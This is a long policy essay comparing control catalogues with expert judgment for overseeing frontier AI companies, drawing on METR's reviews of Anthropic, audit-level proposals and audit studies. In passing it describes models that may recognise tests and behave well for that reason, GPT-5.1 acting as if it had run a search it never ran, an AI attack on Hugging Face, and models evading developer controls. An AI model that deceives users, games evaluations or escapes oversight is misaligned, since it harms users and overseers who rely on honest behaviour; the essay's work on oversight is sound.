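Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

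The argument they had to assess is hard to audit item by item. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models and the results of its alignment tests. Each smaller claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

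Four moderately good reasons can together make a very good one, but only if they would not all fail together. If models had recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason, both the results for the current models and the experience with earlier ones would be less reassuring than they look. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument. An auditor could confirm that evidence exists for each of the four claims, but to judge how much the claims overlap, she would need to understand how the tests work and how a model might recognise them. Control AIS-13 covers sandboxing during training and evaluations, which takes up one heading in an appendix to Anthropic's argument.

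METR had much more information on automated R&D. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and received a private version of the risk report.

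*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research, and the private one was less reassuring. In public, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

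An auditor who compared the public sentence with the private estimate would have found no error, since 1.97 is less than two. But readers could easily have thought Anthropic's figure was well below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

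Experts with weeks of access could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, but METR's figures were too imprecise to give the yes or no that a rule with a threshold needs. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests on an index of test scores, which METR found was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it attributed this to what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing does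 not show that METR's review caused the announcement.

The August report also contained a point in favour of routine checks. Anthropic disclosed that a *classifier*, an automated filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, had a gap that nobody noticed for eleven months. Regular testing of the filter seems more likely to find such a gap than expert review of a written argument.

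### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor because it lacks the independence, staff and legal authority.

On independence, Gyges starts with METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free *tokens*, the units of text the companies use to set charges for their models, and Gyges thinks these could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces ten million dollars of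 METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are Anthropic investors. Gyges suspects Coefficient Giving always intended the money for METR, but concedes this is impossible to prove.

The tokens are the easiest part to defend, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and METR mostly used the tokens from its autumn assessment to analyse data. The social ties are harder to dismiss, although a reviewer with no connection to the AI industry might not know enough to question a staff survey or a training method. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic, pointing out the miscounted survey answer and concluding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold.

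That record is encouraging, but it comes from easy cases. In both reviews of automated R&D, METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what METR would write, or how Anthropic would respond, if METR concluded that an important model was too dangerous to keep using.

In *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied environmental auditors in Gujarat whom the audited plants chose and paid. They found that this arrangement encouraged corruption and false reports of emissions, while independent auditors reported more accurately. METR is in between, since Anthropic chose it but does not pay its salaries. A company that hires an auditor to check it against a catalogue creates the same conflict of interest, perhaps a worse one. The catalogue's advantage is that a second auditor can recheck whether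 a route was open more easily than she can recheck an opinion.

Gyges objects that METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands, so METR could not even record everything Anthropic does. This is true, but expert reviewers do not need to see everything if they choose well what to examine. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to grow if it can find the people. For now, six people could investigate a few important questions thoroughly, but could not continuously monitor a company whose agents work day and night.

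Gyges ranks the lack of authority last, but METR's supporters have the most trouble answering this objection. Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, and METR's staff know it. The October terms, which Anthropic announced after Gyges wrote, protect METR's right to publish its conclusions but do not oblige Anthropic to let METR back in after an unwelcome report. Expelling METR would attract attention, which might embarrass a company that had promised outside scrutiny. Whether embarrassment would be enough to deter Anthropic depends on how much it stood to lose by letting METR stay.

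### What the public can't see

METR raised a different problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment more than it would like.

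This is a serious drawback, because the main safeguard against a mistaken expert is that other people can examine her reasons. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group might have interpreted it differently, and readers have no way to find out.

To limit the damage, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in March, METR had the unredacted text and assessed whether Anthropic's reasons justified each kind of redaction. Apollo Research would go further and have an outsider examine sensitive material but publish only the conclusion. Readers could then judge that conclusion only by the reviewer's reputation, which makes Gyges's questions about independence more important.

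A company could also show the same confidential evidence to two groups and have them reach their conclusions separately. If they disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was ambiguous without seeing it. OpenAI, which has four assessors, could try this soon if it gave at least two of them the same question. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need repeatable tests and expertise as well as access.

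## The case for combining them, and the case that access and power matter more

Most serious proposals for overseeing AI companies use both control catalogues and expert judgment. People who favour a combination mostly disagree about which requirements to write down now and how much freedom to leave the auditor.

Other critics think this debate is secondary. In their view, oversight will fail with or without a control catalogue if the company pays the overseer, decides what she sees and can ignore her conclusions.

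### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles and moving towards rules. They offer a test for how specific each requirement should be, and they apply it to one requirement at a time because the same law can sensibly include both a broad duty to contain models and an exact deadline for reporting incidents.

The test has two parts. First, a policymaker sets an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be. She asks how well people understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' incentives match the public interest. Second, she decides whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should write the details. She asks who has the expertise and information, how often the details will change, and whether anyone can correct the writers if they serve the industry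 instead of the public.

Schuett and colleagues applied this test to model evaluations in 2024 and concluded that the requirement should stay abstract, because methods were new and changing quickly and there were no established best practices. The hardest part was *elicitation*, getting a model to show everything it can do, for example by giving it tools or extra training. The best technique differs between models, so if a rule prescribed one procedure, a company could follow it exactly and honestly report that a model lacked an ability that better elicitation would have revealed.

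AI companies also had the most skilled staff and knew their own models best, so Schuett and colleagues would keep even the voluntary standards general. A slightly more specific requirement could make companies test for named kinds of ability, involve independent third parties and take the results into account before release.

The test gives a different result for requirements to report information to governments. These can be quite specific, because officials already know roughly what they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. Requirements for security controls fall between the two cases.

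Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the question about incentives gives a less clear answer. If companies' interests differ from the public's, they may interpret principles to suit themselves, which favours rules, but they may also look for loopholes in rules, which favours principles. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight. Regulators would need access to information, power to correct bad practices and much more expertise, and some might work permanently in the companies' offices. If a government adopted the principles before it had such regulators, companies would mostly be supervising themselves.

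It is also unclear when a practice is mature enough to become a rule. Schuett and colleagues expect more rules as best practices emerge and regulators become more capable, but they set no threshold. US nuclear regulation moved the other way, shifting from detailed rules towards principles starting in the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome without preventing accidents such as Three Mile Island. The comparison is imperfect because early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, while AI regulators know less.

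### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed combination. Every audit would follow a standard process and end with a report in a standard format. Within that process, auditors would choose their own methods and criteria, and could widen the scope if they found something worrying. The company could correct factual errors but could not influence the conclusions.

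Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who checks only the main public product might correctly find it safe and miss an internal model with fewer restrictions. They also want each report to state which of four levels of assurance the audit provides, so that readers know how much the auditor could have missed.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
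|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal information, and company statements taken largely on trust | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Internal records, samples of training logs, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
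| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they thought that, with heavy investment in the necessary methods, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

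The levels would make audit results much easier to interpret. "We found no evidence of danger" means little after three weeks with a company's product, and considerably more after two years with access to everything. However, the levels describe access and effort, and nobody has yet shown how much more dangerous behaviour auditors find at level 2 than at level 1. Several of the paper's contributors also work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal.

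### Laws and proposals that mix the two

The European Union already combines rules, principles and outside judgment in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess serious risks and decide whether they are acceptable, using criteria that the companies largely define themselves. It also sets exact deadlines, such as five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a company's model. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

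The AI Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and its timetable allowed the Commission to start enforcing them a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the power to order a withdrawal is less useful against danger that arises while a company is still testing a model privately.

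California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies, which write the frameworks they must follow. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, though they do not have to use any. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented an earlier version of the bill as building on a "trust, but verify" approach. The final law does not provide for inspectors or require audits. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed.

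The law also covers fewer dangers than the European Code. Brundage and colleagues compared both with their own four categories of risk and found that the Code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security, while SB 53 fully covers only information security. This difference mattered in 2026, when the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener considers that omission a mistake.

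States have continued to legislate. New York and Illinois now have their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that California's governor had signed further bills by September 2026, on subjects including independent audits. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

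Dario Amodei would go further than SB 53. In November, he outlined five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes what they would require. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

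The remaining two principles concern speed. Amodei would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve later AI systems, perhaps with a waiting period, and moderate the pace of progress across the industry. An auditor can check compliance with a waiting period by comparing dates, but must use judgment to decide whether a risk is "unacceptable".

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. Stanton reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. One academic Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation, while another thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones. It also moved its next training run from November to January to allow more time for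 security and alignment work, but it could reverse either decision.

### Audits as reassurance

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case for doubting audits in general in *The Audit Society* (1997). By then, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that these audits often reassured people more than they informed them. A clean report allowed ministers and the public to stop worrying, even if the auditor had learned little about how good the work was.

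One reason is that auditors check the systems an organisation uses to control its work and seldom watch the work itself. Power called this the "control of control". The Cloud Security Alliance's sandboxing check works this way, since it relies mostly on the company's own tests.

Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, so the audit changes almost nothing. Or it may reshape the work to make it easier to audit, even if the work gets worse. For example, an AI company might spend its best engineers' time on evaluations that give tidy scores and neglect strange behaviour that is hard to measure. When a scandal shows that an audit has failed, people often demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing works.

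This criticism also applies to expert reviews. METR's reports can reassure people who cannot see the redacted evidence behind them, and a respected reviewer's reputation may reassure them more than a certificate would.

Power's account is persuasive about why organisations want audits, but it does not measure how often audits miss serious problems. It is also hard to disprove. If an audit finds nothing, its supporters can call the audit empty comfort, and if it finds a problem, they can say there were worse ones elsewhere. An experiment comparing honest and dishonest auditing would be more informative.

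### The Gujarat auditors

Duflo and colleagues' 2013 study of environmental auditors in Gujarat was such an experiment, separate from their trial on inspectors' discretion. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect the plant to hire someone else next time.

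The researchers worked with 473 plants over two years and randomly chose about half for a new system. Plants in this group no longer chose their auditors. Instead, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

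Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which is where a dishonest auditor would put them. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most.

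Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had simply found better auditors.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that precise requirements are enough. The auditors had numerical limits and standard measurements, which are about as clear as a regulator could want, and still gave false reports on a large scale.

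But the experiment does not show that money matters more than the form of oversight. Auditors in both groups checked plants against the same limits, so the researchers could not compare lists with expert judgment. They also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or the reward for accuracy.

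Repeat measurements like Gujarat's would also be easier to use with a control catalogue than with expert judgment. If METR concludes that a model probably has no hidden aims, a second expert may disagree without showing that METR was dishonest or careless.

### Money, access and power over AI companies

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, the plan called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer and a rating and assignment system meant to stop companies from picking the most lenient one. These safeguards resemble the Gujarat reform.

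A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress was less strict about payment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. That condition would forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but on its own it would not stop an evaluator from worrying that she would lose the next contract if her report was critical. Even Brundage and colleagues let companies pay their own auditors below level 3, where they rely on safeguards such as disclosure and limits on moving between auditors and companies. From level 3 upwards, they require someone else to pay.

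Access is a separate problem, because an honest evaluator can still be misled by what a company leaves out. Amodei acknowledged this in September when explaining why Anthropic's long risk reports were not enough: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Brittney Ball (2026) quotes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as evidence that a report's length is a poor guide to its completeness. Embedded evaluators can find some omissions if their agreed scope is wide enough.

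Even an independent evaluator with full access may be unable to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The known damage from the attack on Hugging Face was far below this threshold, so officials would have had to argue that something much worse was imminent.

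Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Anthropic has since promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei's November principles, which are not yet a bill, would set a much broader standard by allowing the government to act on any "unacceptable risk".

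Giving officials more power would not settle the choice between lists and judgment. An official who can block a model still has to work out whether it is dangerous, and a company whose release is blocked will demand reasons. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Written criteria would help officials defend their decisions, but criteria that are too narrow may leave them unable to act on a danger their experts have correctly identified.

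### What each position predicts

If supporters of control catalogues are right, audits against detailed requirements should reveal serious weaknesses before a disaster. Inspectors with more precise standards should agree more often, and organisations that meet more of the requirements should have fewer serious failures. The case for catalogues is much weaker if audits usually report weaknesses only after the damage is public.

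If supporters of expert judgment are right, the worst failures should often occur in organisations that had passed their routine checks. Experts who were free to investigate should have noticed warning signs that the checklists missed, and reported them in time for someone to act. This view would be weaker if experts with broad discretion saw the same evidence and were reassured by it.

People who favour a combination could explain almost any failure by saying the overseer had the wrong mix of lists and experts. A fairer test is to look at where each method fails. Lists should do well on familiar problems that people know how to fix, and badly on new dangers or unexpected combinations. If lists also miss familiar problems, adding experts for the unfamiliar ones will not be enough.

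If access and power matter more, similar forms of oversight should give very different results depending on who pays the overseers, what they can see and whether they can act. In many failures, it should turn out that an overseer knew about the problem but kept quiet or could not intervene, or that the problem was hidden where she could not look. It would count against this view if independent overseers with full access and strong legal powers still regularly failed to recognise the danger.

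## Two ways a list can miss the failure that matters

Supporters of control catalogues accept that a list can miss new dangers. They dispute how often this happens, and whether a company that spent less time on the list would put that time to better use. A statistical estimate from 1953 helps with the first question, and an economic model from 1991 helps with the second. The numbers in both worked examples are illustrative.

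### Estimating what is missing

Suppose investigators have recorded 50 incidents of dangerous AI behaviour and sorted them into kinds. Some kinds, such as agents giving themselves extra permissions, turned up repeatedly, while 15 turned up only once. The investigators want to know the chance that the next incident will be of a kind they have never seen.

The standard answer comes from a paper about animals. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered someone who samples animals at random and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. Good's estimate is

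n₁ / N

where N is the number of animals in the sample and n₁ is the number of species that appear in it exactly once. Good credited the mathematician Alan Turing with the formula behind this, and statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate. For the 50 incidents it gives 15/50, or 30%.

We can see why it works by leaving out each of the 50 incidents in turn and checking whether it would have been new to someone who knew only the other 49. That is true of the 15 incidents whose kind appeared only once.

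So if a catalogue had a control for every kind of incident on record, there would still be about a 30% chance that the next incident was of a kind it was not written for. The catalogue might stop that incident anyway, since a closed network route blocks an escape whether or not anyone has seen the method before. Its writers can also include failures they have only imagined. The estimate therefore measures gaps in the record of past failures, and a good catalogue can cover some of those gaps.

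Fifty incidents are too few for a precise figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that with probability at least 1 − γ the estimate is wrong by no more than

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 50 incidents and 95% confidence, the error bound is about 74 percentage points, which is useless. For 5,000 incidents, it would be about 7 points. The bound covers the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller, but a difference between 20% and 30% still means little with only 50 incidents. METR's collection of 44 incidents would have the same problem.

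### Broad and narrow kinds

The estimate also depends on how finely the investigators sort the incidents. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, applied Good's idea to recordings of human movement from wearable sensors. They began with 14 activities, then divided these by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 kinds. A larger share of the same recordings then belonged to kinds with very few examples.

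Two studies of AI failures reached very different results, probably in part for this reason. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) grouped the failures from 5,001 real coding-agent sessions into 538 narrow categories. They drew sessions at random and tracked the chance that the next one would contain a new kind of failure. That chance started at about 15%, the overall failure rate, because every failure is new at first. It fell slowly, to below 10%. Even if it had fallen to 5%, a third of failures would still have been new.

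OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer surprises. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. They tracked 20 broad categories and analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They knew of only one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in that period, which they called "calculator hacking", and their audit of GPT-5.4 found nothing new. In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

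This is good evidence that most failures in ordinary chat are familiar ones, which supports using lists. But a catalogue's writer can reduce the share of failures that count as new by making its items broader. An item such as "the agent deceives its user" would cover almost any future deception, but an auditor would need judgment to apply it. A ban on direct internet routes takes very little judgment to apply but covers far less. It is hard for a catalogue to have both precise items and wide coverage.

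### When a new model changes the odds

Good assumed a random sample from a population that stays the same. Records of AI incidents are not a random sample, because people can record only what they notice, so a model that hides its behaviour well will appear in them too rarely.

New models are a bigger problem. While a system and its uses stay the same, each new kind of failure that testers find leaves fewer to discover, so the chance of a surprise can only fall. Li and colleagues rely on this, and their method can also handle a change in the mix of tasks if the testers know what the change is. If the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily from one test to the next, earlier tests would not help predict later ones, and they call this case "hopeless". A new model falls somewhere between these two cases. It probably shares many faults with the last one, but it may also be able to do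 things that the last one could not, and testers cannot tell from the old record how much difference that makes.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new evaluations, and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish. It then restored limited access. Critics of lists can cite the failures that the existing evaluations missed, though supporters can answer that the next model will face better ones. That improvement is less reassuring the more damage a failure does the first time it occurs.

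The Good-Turing estimate counts a made-up test result and an attack on another company as one failure each, regardless of the damage. Severe failures may also be too rare to appear in any realistic sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. An expert can look specifically for rare and severe failures, but without a sample she can't estimate how many she has missed.

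### Rules that technology has overtaken

Lawmakers have the same difficulty when technology changes after they write a rule. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes several laws that used a measurable proxy for what lawmakers cared about, and failed when the proxy stopped being a good measure of it.

In 1992, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which let people copy music at home but added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected most people to use digital audio tape, and wrote detailed definitions to suit it. These excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. Digital tape never caught on at home. Less than six years after the Act passed, the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that took its music from a computer. A federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not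 apply. The court recognised that this would leave the Act with almost no effect, but considered the wording plain.

An official who asked whether the Rio helped people make digital copies of music would have decided the case easily. The Cloud Security Alliance avoided a similar gap by telling auditors to apply AIS-13 to models as well as tools.

Updating a list frequently helps only up to a point. In 1991, US export controls on supercomputers applied to machines that could perform more than 195 million operations per second. Officials raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, when it reached 85 billion. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have worked. The government still kept this type of control until 2006.

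The Institute's paper does not reject precise rules, because an imperfect rule can still be worth having if it is easy to apply. It recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the rule still serves that purpose, and update it quickly if it doesn't. It also warns that agencies often treat mandatory reviews as box-ticking, so a company that reviews its catalogue every year may still keep an obsolete control.

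### Where the hours go

Even a complete list could make a company less safe if it took effort away from more useful work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

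In one version of the model, the worker cares how long she works but not which task she works on. If only one task earns a bonus, she spends all her time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail. They prove that if work done without any care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed price and offer no bonus for finishing on time.

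For AI oversight, put the company in the contractor's place and the overseer in the homeowner's. The bonus is a certificate or a good audit result. Listed work includes closing network routes and recording sign-offs. Open-ended work includes reading transcripts for odd behaviour and following leads. Suppose the company's safety staff have 100 hours, and the safety benefit is

10√L + 20√O

where L is the hours they spend on listed work and O is the hours they spend on open-ended work. The square roots mean that the first few hours of either kind do the most good. In the best split, one more hour would add the same benefit in either place, so 5/√L = 10/√O, which gives O = 4L. The staff should therefore spend 20 hours on the list and 80 on open-ended work, for a benefit of about 224. If the company earns credit only for listed work and responds as the model predicts, they will spend all 100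 hours on the list, for a benefit of 100.

If the two weights change places, so that listed work matters more, the list-only plan is worth 200, or about 89% of the best.

| Hours on listed / open-ended work | Benefit if open-ended work matters more | Benefit if listed work matters more |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 95 / 5 | 142 | 217 |
| 80 / 20 | 179 | 224 |
| 20 / 80 | 224 | 179 |
| 0 / 100 | 200 | 100 |

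More generally, if listed work has weight a and open-ended work has weight b, the list-only plan achieves a/√(a² + b²) of the best possible benefit, or 71% when the weights are equal.

Lists therefore work well when most of the danger comes from known, recurring failures, such as open network routes and unread logs, and badly when most of it comes from problems nobody has specified. Kaplow would also expect rules against recurring failures to be worth the effort of writing. Nobody has measured how much of the danger at a real AI company comes from each kind of problem. A high Good-Turing estimate would be a reason to rely more on open-ended work, but only if experts can find new kinds of failure by looking for them.

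In the table, moving just five hours away from the list helps in both cases, which makes a mixture look easy. That result comes largely from the square roots, which give the first hours the most effect. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and an expert who needs weeks to understand a company may achieve nothing in her first five hours.

### When a list is still worth having

The example also fixes the total at 100 hours, and this may be its most important assumption. With the original weights, 100 hours on the list alone produce the same benefit as 20 hours in the best split. A company that would otherwise spend less than 20 hours on safety would become safer if a catalogue made it spend 100, even if it spent all 100 on the list.

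Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed price has a similar limit. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, as many teachers teach more than the test requires. An AI company in a hurry to release a model may be less conscientious, and if the overseer drops the list, the company may do neither the work that was on it nor the work it left out.

Listed work can also make open-ended work easier. For example, a rule that requires complete logs gives an investigator something to search. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that there is more reason to reward a measurable task when doing it makes another task easier. A catalogue's writers could therefore favour controls that produce evidence for experts to use.

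When the tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving them to different people. One worker does the measurable tasks and earns strong rewards, while the other does the rest for steadier pay. An AI company could have one team for its catalogue and another for open-ended investigation, each with its own budget. This would work only if managers could not move the investigators to catalogue work whenever an audit was due.

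Rewards can also distort the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test so that her own performance rating would improve. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that overseers usually respond to a failing measure by building a better one, but that they also need a way to notice when their measures are failing. In the worked example, gaming would lower the weight on listed work, because some of the hours spent on it would improve the score without improving safety.

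### What judgment costs

Both models are too favourable to experts. The Good-Turing calculation estimates how much the record lacks, but not whether an expert would find it. The multitask example assumes that time spent on open-ended work is well spent.

Experts forget things. Suppose a reviewer should make 40 routine checks and remembers each one 95% of the time. If her lapses are independent, she will complete all 40 in only about 13% of her reviews. A written list largely removes this problem.

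Experts are also inconsistent. If half of all open-ended hours go to leads that a better expert would have ignored, the average weight on that work falls from 20 to 10. The best plan is then to spend 50 hours on the list and 50 on open-ended work, for a benefit of about 141. The list-only plan achieves 71% of the best plan's benefit instead of 45%.

Expensive expert time has the same effect. If an hour of expert time costs four times as much as an hour of listed work, a company with the original weights and enough money for 100 hours of listed work should spend half the money on the list. The other half buys only 12.5 expert hours, and the total benefit is again about 141. Long lists can be expensive too, which was one reason US regulators in 2007 replaced a detailed standard for auditing financial controls with one that gave auditors more discretion.

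If experts waste half their time and cost four times as much, the best plan is to spend 80% of the money on the list. Spending all of it on the list achieves about 89% of the best result, as it did when listed work mattered more.

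## Did audits of internal controls find the accounting failures that mattered?

Since 2004, auditors have had to test the financial controls of most large US public companies and publish an opinion on them. Researchers can compare those opinions with problems later found in the accounts, which provides real data to supplement the earlier worked examples.

The requirement comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404 concerns *internal control over financial reporting*, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep serious errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, a company might have one employee approve a payment and another record it.

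### What section 404 requires

Section 404(a) requires the managers of almost every public company to assess its financial controls at the end of each financial year and state in the annual report whether those controls are effective. Managers who know of even one *material weakness*, a flaw serious enough that a large error in the accounts could go unnoticed, cannot call the controls effective.

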